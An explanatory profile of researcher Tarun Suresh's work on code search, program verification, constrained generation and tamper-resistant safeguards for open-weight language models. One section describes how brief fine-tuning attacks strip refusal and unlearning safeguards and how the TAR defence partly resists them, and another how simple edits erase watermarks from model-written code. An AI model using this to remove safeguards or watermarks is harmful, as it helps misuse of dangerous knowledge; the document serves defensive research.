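# Tarun Suresh: research on language model safeguards, constrained generation and verification

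## Education, collaborators and publications

Tarun Suresh is a computer scientist who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of their papers come from work with research groups at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). Some of this work is on how to stop a publicly released model from giving harmful help even after someone has altered it, and how to put a guaranteed limit on the probability of a forbidden output. Other papers are about forcing a model's output to follow a formal format. Some results rest on experiments, some on mathematical proofs together with benchmark scores, and some on bounds that a computer calculates for a particular model and prompt. Suresh has also worked on code search and on proving programs correct.

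### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) defines a forward pass as one run of the model on the text so far, which returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a special token ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the end token after it has 0.4, that one-word response has a probability of 0.2. A model therefore has a distribution over a vast number of possible answers to a prompt, rather than a single answer. People will only ever see a tiny fraction of them,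 which makes it hard to guarantee how the model will behave.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during its training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. A safeguard is a change to a model meant to stop it giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or removing hazardous knowledge. Suresh co-authored *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which points out that a handful of fine-tuning steps can undo ordinary safeguards in an open-weight model.

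### Education and collaborators

Suresh graduated summa cum laude from UIUC in December 2025 with a B.S. in Computer Science and Statistics. In May 2026, their website listed them as an incoming PhD student in computer science at Stanford University. Nearly all the research below therefore dates from their undergraduate years.

Suresh's longest-running collaboration is with Gagandeep Singh and Sasa Misailovic, professors at UIUC, and the researchers Debangshu Banerjee and Shubham Ugare. Members of this group worked with Suresh on a study of watermarks in model-written code, four constrained-generation methods (SynCode, IterGen, CRANE and DINGO), and two verifiers (RABBit and BEAVER).

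Suresh worked with a different group of collaborators on the safeguards paper. It lists him under UIUC and Lapis Labs, while several other authors are listed under the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. Lapis Labs is a student-led research group at UIUC that grew out of a campus AI club. Adams (2024), in *Illinois CS students lead their own research at Lapis Labs*, reports that work on the paper began in 2023 and that an early promising result drew in more senior researchers, who helped scale up the experiments.

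Suresh has worked on code search mostly with Revanth Gangi Reddy and, on the two main papers, Heng Ji, both at UIUC. *CoRNStack* (Suresh, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2024), which Suresh worked on during an internship at the company Nomic AI, provides training data for code search. *SweRank* (Gangi Reddy, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is about finding the code that a bug report concerns. While still at UIUC, Suresh also worked on program verification with Anjiang Wei and Alex Aiken of Stanford. *InvBench* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), since renamed *Quokka*, tests whether language models can speed up proofs about programs.

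### Publications and authorship

A database of computer science authors lists 20 entries for Suresh in 2024 and 2025 (*Tarun Suresh*). Three are earlier versions of other entries, which leaves 17 separate works. Two more papers, both from December 2025, bring the total to 19. One is *BEAVER*, and the other is *SweRank+* (Gangi Reddy, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual sequel to *SweRank*. The list includes two papers on reward models and preference-based training, in which a model learns from human preferences between outputs. It also includes two reasoning benchmarks: SATBench, built from logic puzzles, and CodeARC, on inferring a program from its behavior.

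The safeguards paper and *CoRNStack* appeared at ICLR 2025, *CRANE* at ICML 2025, *DINGO* at NeurIPS 2025 and *SweRank* at ICLR 2026, all main machine learning conferences. *BEAVER* and *Quokka* were talks at an ICLR 2026 workshop, and workshops usually review papers more lightly. Suresh reports on their website that models from their research have over one million downloads. Download counts can include repeat and automated downloads, so they are a poor guide to how many people use the models.

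Author lists in this field usually put the people who did most of the work first and the supervising professors last, and an asterisk marks equal contributors. Suresh shares an asterisk on five papers: *CRANE* and *DINGO* with Banerjee, *BEAVER* with Nalin Wadhwa, *CoRNStack* with Gangi Reddy, and *SweRank* with Gangi Reddy and JaeHyeok Doo. This is good reason to call Suresh a co-lead of those projects, but it does not show who had the idea, wrote a given proof or ran a given experiment.

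Suresh contributed to the method in the safeguards paper, but it can't fairly be called Suresh's own. Suresh is sixth of fifteen authors, though Tamirisa's personal page, *Rishub Tamirisa*, puts Suresh fifth. Only Rishub Tamirisa and Bhrugu Bharathi have asterisks by their names, and Adams names Tamirisa as project lead.

Suresh does not appear to have published essays, interviews or forum posts on AI risk. Their published positions come from co-written papers. For instance, Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer whose open-weight model is easy to repurpose for serious harm may inadvertently fall short of the reasonable care that tort law requires. That paper has fifteen authors, so its argument can't be taken as Suresh's personal view of AI regulation.

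### Training data for code search

In code search, a programmer describes a piece of code in ordinary language and a system ranks the available functions (named, self-contained blocks of a program) by how well they fit. The ranking usually comes from an embedding model, which turns the description and each function into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for matching pairs close together and pushes the others apart, so the system can search by comparing the description's list with each function's.

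Training data of this kind is easy to collect because public code holds hundreds of millions of functions with a docstring, a short description written inside the function. But many docstrings describe the code poorly or describe something it does not do. Suresh and colleagues used an existing embedding model to filter pairs of docstrings and functions from The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code. They kept a pair only if the function ranked among the two closest matches to its docstring and the similarity score exceeded 0.7. This filter, and some thinning to balance the languages, left 21 million examples in six programming languages. A separate language model, used as a judge, rated 77.1% of a sample of these pairs correct, compared with 52.9% for the unfiltered collection.

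The team also gave each example "hard negatives", functions that resemble the right answer but are wrong, and drew harder ones as training went on. The resulting model, CodeRankEmbed, has 137 million parameters and scored 77.9 on the benchmark CodeSearchNet. CodeSage-Large, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 71.2. On this benchmark, each query scores 1 if the right function comes first, one half if second, one third if third and so on, and the final score is the average multiplied by 100.

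That comparison overstates the importance of model size. CodeT5+, the runner-up in the same test, scored 74.2 with only 110 million parameters, although it had the advantage of training on CodeSearchNet data. Better evidence for the dataset comes from trials in which the team trained on a tenth of the data and added one technique at a time. Filtering raised the score from a baseline of 56.7 to 63.3, hard negatives raised it to 71.4, and refining how the negatives were chosen added just over a point more. The team removed exact matches with the test sets but not near-duplicates, so the remaining overlap may have inflated the scores.

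### From bug report to function

Bug reports are awkward search queries because they describe a failure rather than the function someone wants, and they are long, at about 460 tokens in one common benchmark compared with 12 for a typical code-search query. Before *SweRank*, the strongest systems for finding the code to change were agents, language models that explore a codebase over several turns by opening files and searching for patterns. Gangi Reddy and colleagues instead treated the problem as ranking. They collected real bug reports from 3,387 Python projects, paired each report with the functions that developers had changed to fix the bug, and applied the same filtering and hard negatives as in *CoRNStack*.

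Their system uses an embedding model to select a shortlist of functions and a larger language model to rank them. Such rerankers are normally trained on complete rankings, but the team knew only a correct function for each report. They therefore trained the reranker to name that function first and relied on its earlier training on ranked text to order the rest.

The team tested *SweRank* on SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 274 involved changes to existing functions. The best version placed every function that needed changing in its top ten for 88.69% of the issues. LocAgent, the best of the agents, reached 77.37% with the model Claude 3.5. The team put the cost per issue at 1.5 cents for their reranker and 66 cents for LocAgent. Claude 3.5 is now several generations old, so the accuracy margin, which dates from spring 2025, may not hold against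 current agents. The cost advantage is more durable because the reranker only has to output a list of identifiers, while an agent generates long chains of reasoning.

To measure how much improved search helps with repair, Gangi Reddy and colleagues fed the results of different search methods into SWE-Fixer, a system that edits code. It fixed 22.6% of issues with LocAgent's results and 24.5% with those of *SweRank*. Even when given the correct file every time, it fixed only 25.9%, so editing was the bottleneck, at least for that system. Every search method had single-digit accuracy when a fix touched more than five functions.

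The sequel to *SweRank*, on which Suresh is fifth of ten authors, extends the training data to ten programming languages. Gangi Reddy and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on Python alone and on all ten languages. Top-ten accuracy on a multilingual benchmark was 55.98% with Python alone and 62.39% with all ten, and accuracy on Python did not fall. They also built an agent that calls the ranker repeatedly and rewrites its query between calls, which brings back some of the multi-turn search that *SweRank* was designed to avoid.

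### Language models and program verification

Program verification aims to prove that a program meets some condition on every possible run. This is a stricter standard than for a search system, which can be useful even if it is wrong about one issue in ten. Loops are the main obstacle, because a loop may repeat any number of times and a verifier cannot check each pass separately. The verifier instead needs a loop invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass.

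Wei and colleagues give the example of a program in which a variable x must never equal 145 when the loop ends. That x is greater than 0 is an invariant, meaning it holds throughout the loop, but it doesn't rule out 145. A stronger invariant is that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, which rules out 145 because 145 leaves a remainder of 5. No algorithm can find a strong enough invariant for every program, so good guesses can help, and the team had language models supply them.

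UAutomizer, a conventional verifier that uses no language model, then receives two queries for each guess:

- whether the guessed invariant holds on every run of the program;
- whether the target condition holds on every run that satisfies the guess.

If both answers are positive, the target is proved. If the target fails even on the runs that satisfy the guess, it is false for the whole program, because the guess can only rule runs out. Any other result is inconclusive. Wei and colleagues prove that this procedure never gives a wrong verdict, provided that the verifier's definite answers are right. A bad guess only wastes time, so users don't have to trust the language model.

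The results on whether the guesses save time changed between versions of the paper. The September 2025 version covered 226 problems and seven models. OpenAI's o3 did best on the easier half, where it sped up 28.3% of the problems by an average factor of 1.37. On the harder half, no model sped up more than one of the 113 problems. The team also found that earlier verifiers that rely on language models had no significant general advantage over UAutomizer.

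The later version, *Quokka*, covers 866 problems and nine models and has more favorable results. With GPT-5.2 making eight guesses per problem, the system solved 25 problems within a minute that UAutomizer alone could not solve in that time. Two earlier systems, LEMUR and Clause2Inv, each solved 13 such problems after the team upgraded them to the same model. With a 500-second limit, *Quokka*'s gain fell to three problems, so on this benchmark the language model mostly sped up proofs that UAutomizer would have found anyway.

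Wei and colleagues examined by hand 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time, to see why so many guesses had failed to help. Only seven of the guessed invariants were false. In 23 cases the model had returned the condition that needed proof, or something close to it, which left the verifier with the same problem as before.

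## Experiments on safeguards that resist fine-tuning

A company that keeps a language model on its own servers can filter requests and answers. If the company releases the weights, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch such filters off, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights.

In 2024, brief fine-tuning undid the usual safeguards of that kind, refusal training and unlearning (further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject). In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method meant to make such fine-tuning fail. According to their contribution statement, Tamirisa and Bharathi ran the main experiments and set up further analysis experiments, which Suresh and Maxwell Lin carried out.

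### How TAR works

TAR is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it, so that it learns to withstand the attack. Most adversarial training of language models uses hostile prompts. In TAR the simulated adversary changes the weights instead. The method has four steps:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge, the team trained the model to turn its internal representations of hazardous text into random noise.
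2. A simulated adversary fine-tunes the safeguarded model for 64 steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights.
3. The developer measures how well the safeguard has held in the altered model, works out what change would have made it hold better, and applies that change to the original weights, as they were before the attack.
4. The same update includes a retain loss, a penalty for losing ordinary abilities.

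The last three steps then repeat, 750 times in the knowledge experiments.

Calculating the third step exactly would mean tracing the influence of every original weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. The team instead treated the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so that a correction calculated for the altered model applies directly to the original. They also scored the model at several points along each simulated attack, so that each simulation covered attacks of many lengths.

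In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

a · E[T(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after the simulated fine-tuning. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard has held, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. R is the retain loss, which adds the model's error in predicting harmless text to a measure of how far its internal activations have drifted from those of the model before this phase. The factors a and b weight the two losses. The team set a to 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security, and b to 1 for all three.

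The choice of T mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning works by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. An obvious defense, which earlier researchers had used, is to train the model so that this loss is high after an attack. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can become unstable. The team also found that the model learned to make the adversary's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the loss fell and stayed low.

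They got better results by maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens reaches maximum entropy by giving each token a probability of one in 100,000, regardless of which is correct. With this target, the adversary's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. In one later test, the model's entropy stayed close to the maximum for about 200 steps, roughly three times the length of the attacks in training. Simulating longer attacks made the resistance last longer but required more computation.

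### Results on hazardous knowledge and refusal

The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which several of them, though not Suresh, had helped create. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions avoid hazardous information and instead test closely related expert knowledge, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will lack the hazardous information too. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

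The team then ran up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, on each safeguarded model and averaged the scores. RMU, the main earlier method in the table, is an unlearning technique that scrambles a model's representations of the target subject. General knowledge is measured by accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test, excluding the subjects related to each hazard.

| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP after attack, RMU | WMDP after attack, TAR | General knowledge, no defense | General knowledge, TAR |
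|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On biosecurity, the undefended model scored 45.5 points above chance. Before the attacks, the models with TAR and RMU had similar scores, at 28.1% and 31.2%. After the attacks, the model with TAR scored 10.2 points above chance, about 22% of the undefended model's margin, while the model with RMU scored 39.9 points above chance, about 88%. A test without fine-tuning would therefore have missed nearly all of the difference between them.

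Further trials tested each phase alone and showed that the initial safeguard is needed to suppress the knowledge and the adversarial phase to stop attacks from restoring it. The initial safeguard alone brought the biosecurity score down to 27.3%, but attacks raised it to 61.6%. The adversarial phase alone held the score after attack to 35.5%, almost as low as the full method, but that model scored 47.3% before any attack.

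TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, a large loss for a developer whose model competes with others on this kind of test. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while the biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues also report that where TAR kept hazardous knowledge down after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low as well. They regard this as a problem for the attacker, but it could also affect an innocent user whose training data includes some text from the restricted subject.

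This affects how to read the WMDP scores, because a low score can come from a model that lacks a particular kind of knowledge or from one that has become bad at answering questions in general. A model can also score well without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biosecurity questions right, well above 25%. The 22% figure is therefore only a rough measure of what the attackers recovered, though the gap between TAR and RMU is too wide for this imprecision to account for all of it.

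TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. The team used a version of TAR that rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, and tested it against five fine-tuning attacks. Afterwards, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its ordinary refusal training. TAR also made the model worse at conversation, lowering its score from 8.1 to 6.3 on MT-Bench, a test that a language model grades out of ten.

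### The revision and the choice of adversaries

Tamirisa and colleagues said in their original abstract that adversaries could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands" of steps of fine-tuning. In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance was less consistent than the first tests suggested, and that such tests can make safeguards in general look more durable than they are. Tamirisa and colleagues changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the abstract of their February 2025 revision.

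The revision also corrected two mistakes. The data meant to preserve ordinary abilities had contained a significant amount of text from the restricted subjects, which made the first models vulnerable to certain prompts. The team cleaned the data and trained new models. They also fixed a software fault that had made the test attacks present their data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used, so the tests had not measured resistance to unfamiliar orders. After the fix, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000. The body of the revised paper still mentions resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the 500-step result is more reliable.

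Even without such faults, the results would depend on which attacks the team chose. They chose many of the 26 early and added others when an attack broke an intermediate version of TAR. In one case they added a simulated version of a successful attack to the training. The biosecurity score after that type of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is good evidence that developers can repair a known weakness, but it also means that the reported average would have been nearly ten points higher if the team had not found that attack first.

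The average also overstates the protection, because an adversary needs only one of the 26 attacks to work. TAR held scores near chance against most of the attacks but did worse against some whose type or settings differed from those in its training. Tests like these can compare safeguards under the same conditions, and they showed that TAR was far more robust than RMU, but they can't limit what an untried attack would achieve. Even for a fixed model, a sample of answers doesn't establish the probability of a harmful one, which *BEAVER* was built to bound.

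Safeguards across the field have held up poorly in independent tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers who propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best safeguards added after pretraining last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Current defenses of this type also largely failed in *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering.

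### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

By 2025 much of the attention had moved to pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. If the pretraining data contains nothing about a hazardous subject, fine-tuning has to teach that subject rather than bring out knowledge the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total. Another version used a small classifier to clear some of the flagged documents for the last phase of training. The more elaborate filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

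The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues applied after training did worse by a factor of more than ten. They left out TAR because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate, and they cited earlier findings that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure how far filtering beats TAR, though I would not expect TAR to do better in a fair comparison, since its resistance became erratic between 500 and 1,000 steps.

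Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. Developers also have to filter before pretraining, whereas TAR works on a finished model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction and consider filtering less promising for the refusal of harmful requests, which is also where TAR did worst. The durability of filtering also varies by type of model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found it moderately effective at weakening performance on viral proteins but not durable against fine-tuning.

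The newest work, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), partly revives TAR's approach, but applies it during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At regular intervals during pretraining, they then used some of the removed documents to make the model's predictions on medical text worse. This directly raises the cross-entropy loss, which had given the TAR team disappointing results when they tried it against a simulated attack.

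In the largest model tested, with about 1 billion parameters, an adversary needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model's loss on such text down to that of an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens were enough. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The advantage was less clear on medical questions, where a finer-grained form of filtering had caught up by the end of a longer attack. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

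As of November 2026, a determined adversary could remove any existing safeguard from an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available. It cites TAR as part of a promising line of work that has proved hard to make robust. Tse, Galeev and colleagues advise combining several defenses and treating estimates of the remaining risk as less certain than those for a model accessed through a company's own interface. They also suggest releasing riskier models in stages or only to approved users, since a developer cannot recall weights once they are public.

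### Watermarks in model-written code

Suresh was first author of an earlier study of watermarks, a different protection that people may try to remove. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognize later, which could help expose plagiarism or trace malicious programs. In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, a short paper for the Tiny Papers track at ICLR, Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) asked whether watermarks designed for ordinary text can still be detected in Python code after someone edits it.

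The detector recognized between 72% and 82% of the watermarked samples before any editing, but in many cases it recognized fewer than half after simple edits that left the programs' behavior unchanged. Code is easier than prose to alter this much without rewriting it, because two programs can look quite different and do the same job.

The study covered only two watermarking schemes and two models that are now old. Even so, its negative conclusion needs less evidence than a claim of resistance like the one for TAR, because one practical way to erase a watermark is enough to show that it is fragile, while a safeguard that survives 26 attacks may still fail the next. Suresh and colleagues called for watermarks built specifically for code, and others have since worked on the problem. For example, *RoCoMark* (2026) is a watermark meant to survive even when another language model rewrites the program.

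## Proofs and benchmarks for constrained generation

A program can check exactly whether a model's output follows a formal format, even while the model is still writing. This makes correct formatting easier to guarantee than a safeguard's ability to survive every attack. Four of Suresh's papers with the group around Singh and Misailovic build on this. The papers provide mathematical proofs of their guarantees and use benchmarks to measure whether the answers improve.

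### Masking invalid tokens

Software that receives a model's output often needs an exact format. One missing bracket can make a data file unreadable or stop a database query from running. A grammar is a formal set of rules that says exactly which strings are allowed, and constrained generation applies those rules to the choice of each token. Before each choice, the software works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking the grammar. It records them in a mask, a list with a 1 for every permitted token and a 0 for every other. It then multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

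p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σ m(s) · p(s)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, m(t) is the mask's entry for it, and the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to the word "Sure", 0.3 to an opening brace and 0.2 to an opening bracket, and the format requires one of the two symbols. The mask removes "Sure", and the probabilities of the brace and bracket rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

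Masks are awkward to compute because a model's tokens do not match the symbols of a grammar. A single token can contain the end of a function's name, two parentheses and a colon. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a lookup table prepared in advance for each pairing of grammar and model. The table takes up to ten minutes to compute, but the software can then assemble each mask quickly.

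They proved that their masks never exclude a token that could continue a valid text. They also proved that the masks exclude every invalid token if the software looks far enough ahead in the grammar. To save time, the working version looks only one or two symbols ahead, so it can occasionally let an invalid token through.

In a test with 100 requests for JSON, a common format for structured data, the model Llama-2-7B-chat gave 98 invalid responses without SynCode and none with it. Most of the invalid responses had ordinary prose around the data, and explicitly asking for only JSON reduced the number of invalid responses to 41.

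SynCode improved the syntax of programs much more than their correctness. It removed about 96% of the syntax errors in Python and Go code, but the share of a set of Python problems that LLaMA-7B solved on the first attempt rose only from 11.2% to 11.5%. The remaining syntax errors came from programs that were unfinished when the model reached its length limit, because a mask can keep a partial program valid but can't make the model finish it.

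### Backtracking when a rule concerns meaning

Some rules are hard to put in a grammar. A grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries, can require a column name in a certain place, but it does not list the columns of a particular database. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) added backtracking to handle such rules. It records where each grammatical unit, such as a column name or a sentence, begins and ends in the output. A user's program can generate one unit, inspect it and, if it breaks a rule, delete only that unit and have the model try again. A penalty on the rejected tokens makes the model less likely to repeat them.

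On 1,034 SQL problems, nine models averaged 41.6% accuracy with IterGen and 35.2% with SynCode, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. Ugare and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement, which is relative. Three of the models account for more than three quarters of that difference, while Llama-3-8B gained only 1.2 points.

The team also tested whether IterGen could stop models from revealing email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages that often ends up in training data. Each model leaked between 45 and 67 addresses without IterGen and none with it. Backtracking works here because a program can recognize a leaked address as soon as it appears, so it would not help with private information that no program can detect.

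### Why a short answer leaves no room for reasoning

Earlier experiments had found that strict formats can make models reason worse. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gave a mathematical reason for this in one class of cases. A model that reasons step by step uses its own text as working memory, since each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. The model loses this memory when a grammar allows only a final answer.

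Their argument relies on circuits, a standard way to measure how much computation a problem needs. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of such gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than a polynomial. The proof has four steps:

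1. A language model also has a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already shown that a threshold circuit of some fixed depth C can reproduce one forward pass, provided that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
2. If the grammar allows only a finite set of answers, the longest of them has some fixed number of tokens, N. The model therefore runs at most N times, even on a very long question.
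3. Stacking one circuit for each run gives a depth of at most N × C, which is still fixed. The mask adds only a simple multiplication to each run.
4. The constrained model can therefore solve only problems in TC0.

A directed graph is a network of points joined by one-way links. Deciding whether a path leads from one given point to another in such a graph is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. If a model restricted to "yes" or "no" could always answer correctly, TC0 would equal NL, which complexity theorists widely believe to be false. The same limit applies to bigger models, because their number of layers is still fixed, and to models that give one-word answers without a mask, because the limit comes from the length of the answer.

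The remedy is a larger grammar of the form

output → reasoning, answer

in which only the answer has to follow the original rules. Banerjee and colleagues proved that this restores the lost power. For any Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any algorithm, there is a fixed-depth model that can write out the machine's steps as reasoning and then give its answer. Each step of the machine takes one token.

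The theorem shows that a suitable model exists. The proof builds this model around one particular machine, with a vocabulary to match, and ordinary training might never produce anything like it. The theorem therefore does not show that a trained model will reason well when the constraints leave it room to do so.

The negative result is also limited to finite sets of answers. The grammars in the team's experiments allow infinitely many mathematical or logical formulas, a case Banerjee and colleagues leave open. Their proof is a good motivation for the method below, but it does not explain the benchmark results.

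### Switching the constraint on and off

The CRANE algorithm lets a model reason freely and applies the mask only inside answer markers. In the mathematics test, the prompt tells the model, with examples, to put each formula between double angle brackets. The software starts applying the grammar when the model writes the opening marker and stops when the model writes the closing one. A response can contain several marked formulas, so intermediate formulas follow the grammar too.

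The team tested CRANE on two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics problems with variables in place of names and numbers, and the model must answer with a formula. The team also used 203 reasoning problems from FOLIO, which the model must translate into formal logic. Automatic solvers checked the answers on both benchmarks. In the table, "free reasoning" means step-by-step reasoning with no mask, and "always constrained" means a mask from the first token.

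| Benchmark | Model | Free reasoning | Always constrained | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26% | 22% | 31% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 37% | 35% | 39% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| GSM-Symbolic | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24% | 20% | 29% |
| GSM-Symbolic | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21% | 13% | 31% |
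| GSM-Symbolic | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| GSM-Symbolic | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| GSM-Symbolic | QwQ-32B | 43% | 38% | 46% |
| FOLIO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 18.7% | 28.1% | 31.0% |
| FOLIO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0% | 37.4% | 42.4% |
| FOLIO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0% | 39.4% | 46.3% |

CRANE scored highest with every model. Its largest gain over the better alternative was 10 points, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its average gain on GSM-Symbolic was about 5 points. On FOLIO it solved between 6 and 14 more problems than constant constraint, a modest number for a test of this size.

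The GSM-Symbolic results fit the idea that constrained models lose accuracy because they cannot reason, not because of the mask itself. When the models answered with neither a mask nor reasoning, eight of the nine were no more accurate than under constraint. Constant constraint did better than free reasoning on FOLIO, but the FOLIO grammar let models write reasoning in comments. The mask also prevented many errors of form. Llama-3.1-8B's translations were valid 86% of the time under constant constraint, compared with 57% with free reasoning.

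CRANE does not guarantee a well-formed answer, because the mask never applies if the model fails to write the opening marker. With QwQ-32B, the largest model in the test, 12% of the answers were not valid formulas. Repeated sampling can also raise accuracy. With three unconstrained attempts at each mathematics problem, Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of them at least once, compared with 33% in one attempt with CRANE. But the three attempts used over three times as many tokens, and a user would still have to work out which answer was right.

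### Why diffusion models need a different method

SynCode, IterGen and CRANE all assume that a model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a block of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order, which can be faster. An ordinary mask depends on all the text before a position, but in a diffusion model some of that text may still be blank.

One workaround is to take the model's predictions for the whole block and apply masks to them from left to right. This greedy approach picks the most likely permitted token at each position, which can force a very unlikely choice later. Suppose the only allowed strings are "ab" and "ba". For the first position the model gives a 0.6 and b 0.4, and for the second it gives a 0.9 and b 0.1. Since it predicts the two positions independently, the probability of each string is a product:

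| String | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | No |
| ab | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Yes |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Yes |
| bb | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | No |

Without a constraint, the model outputs "aa", which is invalid. Greedy masking accepts "a" in the first position, because a valid string can start with "a", and then allows only "b". The result is "ab", although "ba" is also valid and six times as likely.

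Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, find the most likely valid string by dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. They first turn the format into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a string. Its state after any piece of text determines what may follow. If two beginnings lead to the same state, they have the same possible endings, so the algorithm needs to keep only the more probable one. It fills in a table by the rule

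W(i, q) = max over q′ of [W(i − 1, q′) × V(i, q′, q)]

where W(i, q) is the highest probability of any string of i tokens that leads to state q. V(i, q′, q) is the probability of the likeliest token at position i that moves the automaton from state q′ to state q.

In the example, the best routes to the states after a and b have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. Both states lead to the same final state. The route through a gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the route through b gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so DINGO keeps the route through b and traces it backward to recover "ba". When some positions stay blank for now, DINGO lets each blank lead to any state that a single token could reach.

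In DINGO's mathematics test, one block had 16 tokens and one of the models had a vocabulary of about 126,000, which allows more than 10^81 possible strings. The automaton had only 40 states, so the dynamic program needs on the order of 80 million basic operations, far fewer than checking every string would take. DINGO added less than 2% to the running time in that test.

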